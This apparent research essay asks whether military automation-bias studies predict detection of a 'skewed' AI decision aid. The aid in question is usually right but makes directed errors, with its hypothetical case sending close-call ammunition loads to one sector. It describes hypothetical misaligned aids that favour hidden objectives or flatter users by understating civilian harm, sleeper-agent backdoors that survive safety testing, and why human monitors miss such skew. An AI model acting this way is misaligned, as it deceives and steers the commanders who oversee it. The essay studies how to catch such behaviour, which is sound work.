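# Whether Command-and-Control Trust Research Predicts Detection of Subtly Misaligned AI Advice

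## Command decision aids and the problem of skewed advice

Command and control (C2) is the direction of military forces by commanders and their staffs, together with the systems that support it. A decision aid is software within those systems that sorts information or recommends options while a human decides. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis as early examples. Both went into service in the 1980s with built-in rules that let them engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on.

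Since the 1990s psychologists have studied what people do when an automated system gives them wrong advice, and a few have run experiments with military participants. Few of these researchers considered a system whose advice is mostly sound but favors goals its commander does not share. Whether their findings apply to such a system depends on what the aids do and what the experiments measured.

### What the aids do

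The best-known current example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds and which grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven gathers surveillance and intelligence feeds onto one map. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery and draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and human analysts check the labels. When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches its effects on the same screen.

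Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now let staff question the system in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and ask for possible courses of action. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes commanders using Maven with Claude, Anthropic's model, to generate lists of targets by category and rank them by strategic importance. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes a newer programme, which is meant to use AI agents to scan intelligence continuously and put options before commanders "within seconds". It stresses that the agents will not select or strike targets on their own.

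A ranked list of targets is itself advice, because a staff with time to examine ten out of forty will usually examine the top ten. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on the risks of such software, that the systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

Use of Maven has grown fast since May 2025, when it reportedly had more than 20,000 users. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon research official who said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that took place between those two counts. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield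 Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported a March memo giving the system stable funding as a "program of record", and Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that an October agreement opened it to every Marine Corps command.

Decision aids can also save staff. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used roughly twenty people in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of a targeting cell that had drawn on more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. That leaves only those twenty to notice if something is wrong with the advice.

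The model behind a decision aid can also change. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the terms for using Claude and ordered its vendors to remove the model. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reports that OpenAI has replaced Anthropic in Maven, though earlier in the year CSIS considered it unclear whose model would do so. An officer who has learned over months when to trust the system may therefore be using a different model through a familiar interface.

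### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides it into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person acts on the system's wrong advice.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* illustrates errors of omission with the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel, did not intervene. The paper's example of commission is the Patriot missile system, which mistakenly fired on friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war. It counts those incidents among the most tragic consequences of automation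 bias.

Overreliance means relying on an aid more than its accuracy warrants, so following a wrong recommendation is an error but does not by itself show overreliance. If an officer working alone would choose correctly eight times in ten, the aid is right nine times in ten, and the officer cannot tell its good recommendations from its bad ones, the officer does best by accepting all of them, including the bad ones.

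Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault to automation bias, is rejecting or discounting an algorithm's advice more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compares West Point cadets with the general public, gives the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own. The paper adds that the two faults are not simply two ends of one scale. Strong automation bias rules out strong aversion, but a person without the bias may simply use the tool well.

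### Misalignment and the skewed aid

Unlike the accidental errors discussed so far, "misalignment" as Rosen and Anderson-Samways use the term means that an aid may pursue objectives that diverge from its operators' intent, even though no enemy has tampered with it. This can happen without humanlike desires, because developers train these systems by rewarding some outputs over others, and the reward may not quite match what they meant. Their memo describes a hypothetical aid that learns in this way to put low-value targets that are easy to confirm ahead of high-value ones. Another hypothetical aid tells its users what they would like to hear, for instance by playing down estimates of civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission.

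An aid is skewed if it is mostly sound but makes directed errors, meaning errors that recur in one direction and serve an end other than the commander's. Either misalignment or sabotage could produce a skewed aid. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models that an adversary has altered to behave normally in testing and act against their operators when some trigger appears. An aid with an out-of-date map might also err in one direction, and its recommendations might look the same to the officer reading them, but it is not skewed because its errors serve nobody's end.

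### Two sectors and one supply of ammunition

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the definition, a headquarters has too little artillery ammunition for two sectors, North and South, and an aid recommends which sector should get each truckload. The aid is right nine times in ten. It recommends whichever sector clearly needs the load more, but when the choice is close, it recommends North.

Suppose an aid divides a hundred truckloads between North and South. Eighty are clear cases, which it gets right. Of the twenty close cases, ten should go to North and ten to South, but the aid sends all twenty to North. Its overall accuracy is 90 percent, which is what its users expect, but each of its ten mistakes deprives South of a truckload. In the close cases, where an officer most wants help, its advice is no better than chance.

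The officer from the earlier calculation, who is right eight times in ten unaided, would still gain by accepting every recommendation, making ninety good decisions instead of eighty. This would not be automation bias, but it would send all ten misdirected truckloads to North. Rejecting every recommendation would prevent the skew but discard nine good recommendations for every bad one. Matching reliance to the aid's average accuracy does not protect against the skew, because the average does not measure where the mistakes fall or whom they benefit.

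The setting resembles systems that militaries are planning or buying. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending Maven to ammunition resupply. Their aid, which nobody has built yet, would combine planned targets with units' stocks, the state of supply points and a live route map, and keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send. They also warn that the stock reports it would use are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate. An officer puzzled by a recommendation would therefore have an innocent explanation for it.

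Other products are further along. *New Sustainment Readiness and Maintenance AI Expert* (Vohra, Roland and Lovato) describes "Ask Chief", a US Army chatbot running on an OpenAI model that answers questions about supply and maintenance and recommends ways to improve a unit's readiness. Gallatin AI (2026) announced a contract to provide US Army Europe and Africa with software that forecasts demand and recommends supply and movement plans, which a second company's AI platform will help logisticians validate. The U.S. Air Force says in *Air Force Forges Decision Advantage through Logistics C2 Hackathon* that Maven can recommend which cargo should go first. Each description comes from an organization with a stake in the product, so they are better evidence of intention than of performance. They still show clearly that armed forces intend to use software to advise on who gets scarce supplies.

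### Why the case is taken seriously

Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that the failures on their list have appeared in experiments with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and could plausibly affect military aids. The failure closest to skewed advice is a bias towards escalation, which they report was pronounced when such models were placed in simulated nuclear crises under time pressure. They also cite work suggesting that planted behaviours can survive standard safety measures, including tests in which people deliberately try to provoke those behaviours.

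Applying civilian findings to a military headquarters relies on analogy. The analogy has some support because the same companies supply both civilian and military users, and their models can retain behaviors learned in training when used in a military aid.

The people who are supposed to catch mistakes may also miss them. American policy requires humans to select all targets, but Defense One (2026), citing an accidental strike on a girls' school in Iran, argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than humans can validate its steps. A preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base and had been fenced off years before, a change the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed. The outdated record had nothing to do with an AI system's aims, but it led to a strike even though humans had to approve it. A preference that shows only in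 close calls would be harder to check than an outdated record. CSIS views Maven more favourably and argues that it can speed up targeting without loss of rigour.

Neither Rosen and Anderson-Samways nor CSIS reports a case of a fielded military aid skewing its advice. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, since Maven runs on classified networks and a skew of the North-and-South kind would be hard to see even from inside. Still, without a documented case, the proponents' argument for the threat rests on experiments and inference.

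### What would have to carry over

Experiments on automation bias typically measure whether a participant follows a recommendation that the experimenter knows to be wrong. An officer using a skewed aid faces the same test each time it gives a wrong recommendation. The officer could sometimes pass, for example by overruling a bad recommendation about a truckload and assuming it was a mistake, without ever suspecting a pattern. Here, noticing means coming to believe that the advice leans in some direction, and attribution means identifying the cause of the lean, in particular whether it lies in the system's own aims.

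People can see that something is wrong and still blame the wrong thing. In their 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues recount how faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 local branch managers. Everyone could see that the accounts did not balance, and substantial evidence pointed to the software, yet those who relied on it preferred the unlikely theory that hundreds of managers were thieves. A staff that found South always short of ammunition might likewise blame South's reporting, or its commander.

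Do results on wrong recommendations predict whether officers using a skewed aid would notice the skew? Do they also predict whether officers who noticed it would trace it to the aid?

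## Following a wrong recommendation: the military experiments

Few researchers have deliberately given military participants wrong advice and counted how often they followed it. Kahn and colleagues did this at the US Military Academy at West Point and call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Several of the study's headline numbers are easy to misread, so this section goes through it in some detail.

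### Ten aircraft at West Point

In May 2025 the director of West Point's introductory course in international relations emailed 529 cadets and offered them course credit worth 0.1 percent of the available points for completing a survey. The survey was finished by 236 cadets, in a median time of twelve minutes. Every cadet has to take the course, so the volunteers did not all come from one field of study. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken an identical survey in 2022. To match the cadets, they kept only civilians who had been to university and were no older than 25.

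Each respondent learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. They then completed five untimed practice rounds, with feedback after each answer. Cadets got 77 percent right, while civilians got 52 percent, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Respondents then completed ten scored rounds. In each, they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft with some of its features obscured, and gave a first answer. A "team member" then recommended an answer, and respondents could keep their first one or change it. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that source had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right or wrong. This produced eight conditions. In a ninth, the control, respondents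 received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

So about half of all the recommendations were wrong, and the errors served nobody's end.

Kahn and colleagues counted automation bias whenever a respondent changed their first answer to match a wrong AI recommendation. Cadets did this in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). A second analysis, which adjusts for age, sex, practice accuracy, attitudes to AI and background in AI, predicts much higher rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

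The two pairs differ because they have different denominators. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds, very close to 516. The first pair therefore seems to cover every easier round with AI advice, including the half in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed a wrong recommendation. The second analysis covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong. Halving the first pair's totals gives 20 in 258 for the cadets, or 7.8 percent, and 143 in 796 for the civilians, or 18.0 percent, close to the predicted figures.

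The second pair of figures covers cases where the aid was wrong. Cadets followed the bad advice about one time in twelve, and civilians nearly one time in five. The 95 percent confidence intervals (4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians) do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

### What the 44 percent counts

Kahn and colleagues also report an algorithm aversion rate of 44.4 percent for cadets (229 of 516 rounds) and 45.1 percent for civilians. They conclude that both groups were far more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice, and that whatever made cadets more resistant to bad recommendations did not make them more willing to accept good ones.

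The arithmetic casts doubt on this. Only about 258 of the 516 rounds can have included correct advice. If cadets rejected it in 229 of them, they turned down correct recommendations almost nine times in ten, which would be very surprising for people who mostly say they find AI exciting and useful. It is more likely that the 229 include every round in which the AI was right and the cadet did not change the first answer. Many of those cadets would have been right from the start and kept their answer because the aid agreed with them. The scoring rule fits this reading because it defined following advice as switching to it.

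The number of real refusals depends on how often the cadets' first answers were right, which the published counts do not include. If the cadets did as well as in practice, about 199 of the 258 correct recommendations matched their first answers. The other 59 would have been useful corrections, of which cadets refused about 30. If 70 percent of first answers were right, cadets refused about 48 of 77 useful corrections, and if 85 percent were right, they refused about 10 of 39. The true rate of refusing a good correction could therefore be anywhere from a quarter to three fifths. These estimates are inferences from the counts, not findings of the study, though Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

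The same rule may also miscount some rounds as successful rejections of bad advice. If a cadet's first answer was wrong and the AI then recommended the same wrong answer, the cadet had nothing to change, so the round would count as a rejection. If 77 percent of first answers were right, about 59 of the 238 rejections were of this kind.

A skewed aid could do harm by reinforcing an officer's mistake. An officer who wrongly leans towards North in a close call would receive a recommendation for North and stop worrying about it. Counting changed answers would miss this harm because the officer's answer stays the same.

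### What the cadets relied on

The researchers scored bias only in the five easier rounds, where respondents could check the answer against a guide to the aircraft's features. They excluded the harder rounds, which hid one of the three features entirely, because following a recommendation you cannot check is not clearly an error of judgement. This is reasonable for measuring automation bias, but it removes the cases most like the close calls between North and South, which could not be settled by looking at the screen.

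People also rely on advice more when they cannot check it. The 702 civilians came from a larger survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in countries including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. It also randomised whether each recommendation was right. Respondents changed their answers about three and a half percentage points more often in the harder rounds, after adjustment for other factors.

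The cadets also differed from the civilians in responding to the testing label. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the source was labeled as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was labeled as still in testing. Among the matched civilians, the label made almost no difference (11.7 percent against 11.4). Whether the source was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets (6.5 percent against 6.1).

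Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, since testing is normally a good reason to rely on a system. But in this experiment, advice under either label was wrong about half the time, so cadets gained nothing by relying more on the tested source. The result does show that the cadets responded to an official assurance about quality. A skewed aid could truthfully be given the same assurance. An aid that is right nine times in ten would do well in most tests, and a tester who recorded only its average accuracy would have no reason to withhold the label.

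In the larger survey, respondents with below-average trust in AI paid little attention to the label, while those with above-average trust were substantially more likely to change their answers when the algorithm was labeled as tested. An institution that persuades its officers to trust AI in general may therefore make them more responsive to its labels.

Horowitz and Kahn's best-known result is based on an index that combines each person's familiarity with AI, factual knowledge and experience. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent in the middle and fell to 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overrate their grasp of it.

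The curve doesn't show that teaching officers about AI will protect them from bad advice, because it tracks how often people changed their answers, whether the advice was good or bad. The fall from 25 to 16 percent means that the best-informed people took less advice of both kinds. Horowitz and Kahn do report one result about the quality of the changes. Among respondents who had done poorly in practice, they compared changes that corrected a mistake with changes that introduced one. The share that were corrections rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as background in AI increased.

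In the West Point study, neither background in AI nor practice accuracy predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for cadet status. The cadets' advantage therefore came from something else, perhaps military training, the kind of person West Point admits, or the three years between the two surveys, during which chatbots became common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, but they say they cannot prove that training is the cause.

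### Soldiers who discount the machine

Experiments in two other armed forces point towards too little reliance. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. For these, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real AI system that supports targeting decisions. They found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", above all when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

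Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. Shereshevsky says they found no evidence of automation bias, but he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

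These accounts do not mention a planted error. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description by Shereshevky, Gross and Shandler, likewise describes an experiment that varies whether the intelligence participants assess came from an AI or from human analysts. A preference for human sources falls short of algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because nobody can say that a participant trusted the software too little without knowing how accurate it was meant to be. The experiment also cannot show whether the sceptical participants would have rejected a bad target and approved a good one.

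The participants' choice also differed from the allocation of ammunition. An officer who doubts the evidence for a strike can decline to approve it, which is the cautious choice when civilians are at risk. An officer who doubts a recommendation to supply North has no equivalent cautious option, because the truck has to go somewhere and rejecting the recommendation means sending it to South.

It is unclear how well survey answers predict conduct in a war. Press reports claimed that Israeli operators using Lavender, a system that helped to identify suspected militants in Gaza, had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this reporting was probably wrong, and attribute the way Lavender was used to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. On their account, an officer's scepticism matters less than the rules the officer works under. They apply the same point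 to their own results, noting that if standing procedures require staff to trust a system more than it deserves, staff may follow bad advice without being biased.

The Australian experiment did include errors. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each of twelve video clips, about twenty seconds long, a stranger appeared and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. The rules allowed trainees to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

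The researchers overlaid boxes and labels on some clips to imitate the output of object-recognition software. Of the 24 scenarios, eight had correct labels, eight had incorrect labels and eight had none. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly.

The trainees did need help. In the first series of clips, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, which means they were shooting at people who posed no threat. Accurate labels did not measurably reduce those mistakes, so although the trainees avoided the harm that wrong labels could have done, they also missed the benefit of accurate ones.

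Dobos and colleagues suggest two explanations. They had told participants at the start that the labels could be inaccurate, and people tend to trust what they see for themselves over what a machine reports. Both are plausible in a task where the gunner is looking straight at the stranger. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. The safest conclusion is that the labels mattered much less than the object in the stranger's hand.

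### A false alarm after a good record

Participants in the aircraft and gunner experiments had no chance to get used to a system that worked well. Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, gave its 113 participants that chance. Because 68 percent of them reported no relevant expertise, the study cannot replace a test of officers, but the task resembles one that a high command might face.

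Participants read about five crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had a minute and 45 seconds to look at 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done. Two of the three groups also saw risk assessments that they believed came from a language model trained on military data. Tao had actually written these assessments to suit the experiment.

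The planted error came in the fifth crisis. The indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a first strike. Among participants whose AI had performed well up to then, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of those with no AI. In the third group, which had earlier seen the AI give an absurdly high risk for a quiet scenario, 9.1 percent launched.

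These percentages fit 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44, for a total of 113 people. If those counts are right, the main effect is about eight extra launches. Tao also notes that no group received the same advice from a human expert, so participants might have deferred to any credible adviser.

The study is relevant here because a skewed aid would also have a good record when it gave bad advice. Nearly a third of the participants with a reliable AI followed its recommendation against 25 indicators they could read for themselves. Seeing the AI fail in a way that anyone could recognise protected the third group. A skewed aid would rarely give such a warning, because its mistakes occur where the right answer is hard to see.

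The third group saw two errors, and both exaggerated the danger. Some participants may have concluded that the AI was alarmist, and others that it was generally unreliable. Their decisions not to launch would not show which conclusion they had reached.

Another experiment, *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, mainly compared people with different variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry. Its aid had a fixed reliability of 80 percent, which is much closer to that of the skewed aid than advice that is wrong half the time. Participants decided less accurately and more slowly on the trials in which the aid was unreliable. The extra time may mean that some of them sensed a conflict between the advice and the evidence, but if so, this was not enough to prevent the drop in accuracy. The size of the drop differed between the two genetic groups,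 so some people resisted the bad advice better than others under the same conditions.

### The argument from officers' scepticism

Taken together, the results from West Point, Israel and Australia could support a hopeful argument about skewed aids. None of the researchers makes it, since none of them studied such an aid. It would run as follows:

1. Trained officers are sceptical of advice from AI systems.
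2. People who are sceptical of advice catch more of the bad advice.
3. A skewed aid does harm only when officers act on its bad advice.
4. So trained officers will prevent much of the harm that a skewed aid could do.

The officers and cadets in these experiments were sceptical on average, but nearly all the evidence comes from students and survey answers. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers. More importantly, the scepticism was easy to weaken. A label about testing weakened it at West Point, and more detailed information about the target did so in Israel. Tao's mostly civilian participants followed the AI after four good forecasts. A military aid in routine use would probably arrive with test certificates and supporting detail, and would build up a good record within weeks. If scepticism fades under those conditions, it will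 have faded by the time a skew in the aid's advice could matter.

On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. But the cadets were much less willing than the civilians to call AI "sinister". Kahn and colleagues interpret this as concern about what AI does in practice rather than suspicion of malice. An officer with this outlook would probably see a truckload wrongly assigned to North as an ordinary error.

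The claim that bad advice does harm only when officers act on it is close to true by definition. But it covers officers who were already making the mistake and whom the aid reassured, as well as officers who never formed an independent view. The West Point respondents had to give their own answer before they saw the recommendation, so they had something to compare it with. Staff who open a ranked list of targets or a draft supply order start from the recommendation. They may well follow more bad advice than the cadets did, though none of these experiments compared the two arrangements.

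That leaves the link between scepticism and catching bad advice, on which the argument mostly depends.

### Refusing more and judging better

Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime radar research, treats a person's ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones as separate from their readiness to refuse. Suppose an officer reviewing a recommendation forms an impression of how wrong it looks. Bad recommendations look worse on average, but the impressions overlap because some good recommendations look odd and some bad ones look fine. The officer refuses anything that looks worse than a certain threshold, called the criterion.

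The distance between the average impression that bad recommendations make and the average impression that good ones make, in units of standard deviation, is called sensitivity and written d′ ("d prime"). If H is the share of bad recommendations that the officer refuses and F is the share of good recommendations that the officer refuses, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An officer who refuses good and bad recommendations at the same rate has a d′ of zero, however many that officer refuses.

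An officer who becomes more suspicious of all advice has shifted the criterion, which raises both the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F). To raise H without changing F, an officer must get better at telling good advice from bad.

Two hypothetical officers have the same sensitivity, a d′ of 1. The trusting officer refuses 5 percent of good recommendations and, at this sensitivity, about 26 percent of bad ones. The sceptical officer refuses 30 percent of good recommendations and about 68 percent of bad ones. Each receives a hundred recommendations about a choice between two options, so refusing the recommended option means taking the other. The table shows approximate results for an aid that is wrong half the time and one that is wrong a tenth of the time.

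| Aid and officer | Bad recommendations refused | Good recommendations refused | Wrong decisions in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong half the time, trusting officer | 13 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 40 |
| Wrong half the time, sceptical officer | 34 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 31 |
| Wrong one time in ten, trusting officer | 3 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 12 |
| Wrong one time in ten, sceptical officer | 7 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 30 |

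The sceptical officer does better with the first decision aid, which has the error rate that the West Point researchers used. With the second, which is as accurate as the skewed aid in the truckload example, the sceptical officer makes two and a half times as many wrong decisions as the trusting one. Accepting every recommendation from the second aid would lead to only ten wrong decisions. When an experimenter makes half the advice wrong, doubting it is a good policy, and people who do well in that experiment could do badly with an aid that is usually right.

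The published counts allow a rough test of whether the cadets judged the advice better or merely refused it more often. When a cadet changed an answer to match the AI, the change either introduced a mistake or corrected one. Cadets introduced 20 mistakes this way. If about 258 rounds carried right advice and cadets kept their first answer in 229 of them, they corrected about 29. Had they made the same 49 changes without being able to tell good advice from bad, they would have introduced about 38 mistakes and corrected about 11, because 77 percent of their first answers were right.

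The cadets therefore seem to have had some discernment. On the same assumption, they refused about 90 percent of the bad corrections and about half of the good ones, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.3. The civilians introduced 143 mistakes and corrected about 78. That shows no discernment unless more than about 65 percent of their first answers were right, and their practice score was only 52 percent. These estimates come from small counts and use a practice score in place of a figure that the researchers did not publish. Still, they are the best support in these experiments for the hopeful argument, because they suggest that the cadets were not just refusing corrections indiscriminately.

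The other experiments are less encouraging on this point, mostly because their designs cannot separate the two abilities. The Israeli participants approved fewer strikes when the information came from software, but H and F cannot be calculated without known good and bad targets. The Australian trainees seem to have disregarded right and wrong labels alike. Tao's third group rejected one false warning, but Tao would have needed another scenario, in which the AI correctly gave a high risk, to find out whether the group had become more discerning. If its members had rejected that warning too, the earlier failure would have taught them only to distrust the AI.

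The cadets could also judge the AI's advice by looking again at the wing and tail of the aircraft on the screen. In the close calls between North and South, an officer's sensitivity may be near zero, however sceptical the officer is, because the facts that would show which sector needs the load more are finely balanced or missing.

Refusing recommendations at random can still do some good. Suppose an officer refuses three in ten of the aid's recommendations in the twenty close cases, effectively at random. The officer then refuses three of the ten bad recommendations and three of the ten good ones, so ten truckloads still go to the wrong sector. South lost all ten before, but now South loses seven and North loses three. North's net advantage falls from ten truckloads to four, even though the officer never suspected that North had one. The harm depends on which recommendations the officer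 doubts. Refusing the eighty clear ones at the same rate would send another 24 truckloads to the wrong sector.

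## Monitoring a system that is usually right

Unlike the West Point cadets, a staff officer does not have to form a view before seeing the advice. An officer with forty recommendations to approve before noon can examine the evidence behind all of them, a few of them or none. Checking seems less necessary the longer the aid has been right.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than one should because it is usually right. An officer who approves a truckload for North without opening the stock reports may be complacent. An officer who opens the reports, sees that South has the worse shortage, and sends the truck North anyway because the aid recommended it shows automation bias. Both officers send the truck North, so a researcher who records only the final decision cannot distinguish complacency from automation bias.

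In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley argued that overreliance on automation can lead people to monitor poorly or can distort their decisions. The later review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats these two problems as overlapping, with attention playing the central role in both.

The words "less than one should" matter because checking takes time. If a check takes three minutes and an officer has half an hour, even a diligent officer can check only ten recommendations in a hundred. Leaving the other ninety unchecked is complacency only if the officer could have dropped less important work to check more, but the unchecked recommendations can do the same harm either way.

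### Where attention goes

The mechanism depends on having several things to do. A pilot who neglects the controls soon drifts off course and has to correct it, but neglecting a gauge that an automated system also monitors usually has no consequence. Each glance at the gauge confirms that all is well, so over time the pilot looks less often. The pilot may then overestimate the system's reliability, because someone who seldom checks seldom finds a mistake.

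Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) established the effect with a task of this kind in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

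After about twenty minutes, people were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it changed. The constant condition included a routine that performed poorly throughout, so the result reflects how steady the routine was as well as how well it performed. A plausible explanation is that changes in performance keep prompting people to check.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability changed.

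An automated routine that fails often enough to give researchers plenty of data is much less reliable than most cockpit equipment. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) therefore tested more realistic reliability levels. In two studies, participants flew manually while watching several simulated aircraft displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants would detect a single failure over three sessions.

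*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, a dissertation by Bailey (2004), reports that realistic levels of system reliability severely impaired monitoring. Participants also monitored worse as they gained experience with the system and when the displays demanded more thought. Those who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, monitored worse overall.

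The link between trust and poor monitoring could run in either direction. Trust may make people check less, but people who check less also see fewer of the errors that would reduce their trust. A commander's warning not to trust the aid too much would help in the first case, but in the second it might achieve little unless somebody also made officers check the aid's advice.

### Three displays at once

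Bailey and Scerbo's results suggest that people watch a system less closely as its reliability rises. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) found a different pattern in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*. Their 96 participants each monitored several automated displays that were right 70, 85 and 95 percent of the time, under both high and low workload. Participants caught fewer failures when workload was high, but their success rate changed little with reliability.

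The eye-tracking data help explain why. Participants divided their attention roughly equally among the three displays throughout the experiment, as though they trusted or distrusted the whole set together. Even the best display failed one time in twenty, so the experiment did not test the near-perfect reliability that Bailey and Scerbo studied. But it shows that people who use several components at once may not adjust how much they check each one to its reliability.

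A headquarters could have the same difficulty. Maven already combines several functions on one screen, and resupply may join them. If officers come to trust the screen as a whole, they might check its advice about ammunition less closely because it has been good at finding vehicles in satellite images, even though the two functions might rely on different models and data. Foroughi and colleagues did not test this, but their finding makes it a reasonable concern.

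They also found that participants failed to detect automation misses about two and a half times as often as false alarms. A false alarm gives the operator something to investigate, whereas in a miss the system stays silent when it should have raised an alarm. Decision aids can make both kinds of error. An officer can at least question a recommendation to send a truck North, but would see nothing to question if an aid listed the sectors in need of resupply and left South off in close cases.

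### Checking the work of AI agents

Few of the people in these experiments could have asked the system to explain itself. Newer aids can answer questions, and they can also produce convincing work with hidden flaws. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people check such work.

They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, and several described the mechanism from the aviation studies in their own words. One had checked the system's work carefully at first, but said "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others kept prompting and approving but paid attention only to whether the final result ran.

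The researchers then asked 36 people who knew basic Python to complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

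Participants readily identified the visible failures but resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they had rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They rated their own thoroughness higher on tasks where they caught the defect, averaging 4.14 on a five-point scale, than on tasks where they missed it, averaging 3.49. Asking officers how carefully they checked a recommendation might therefore reveal more than asking how sure they are of it.

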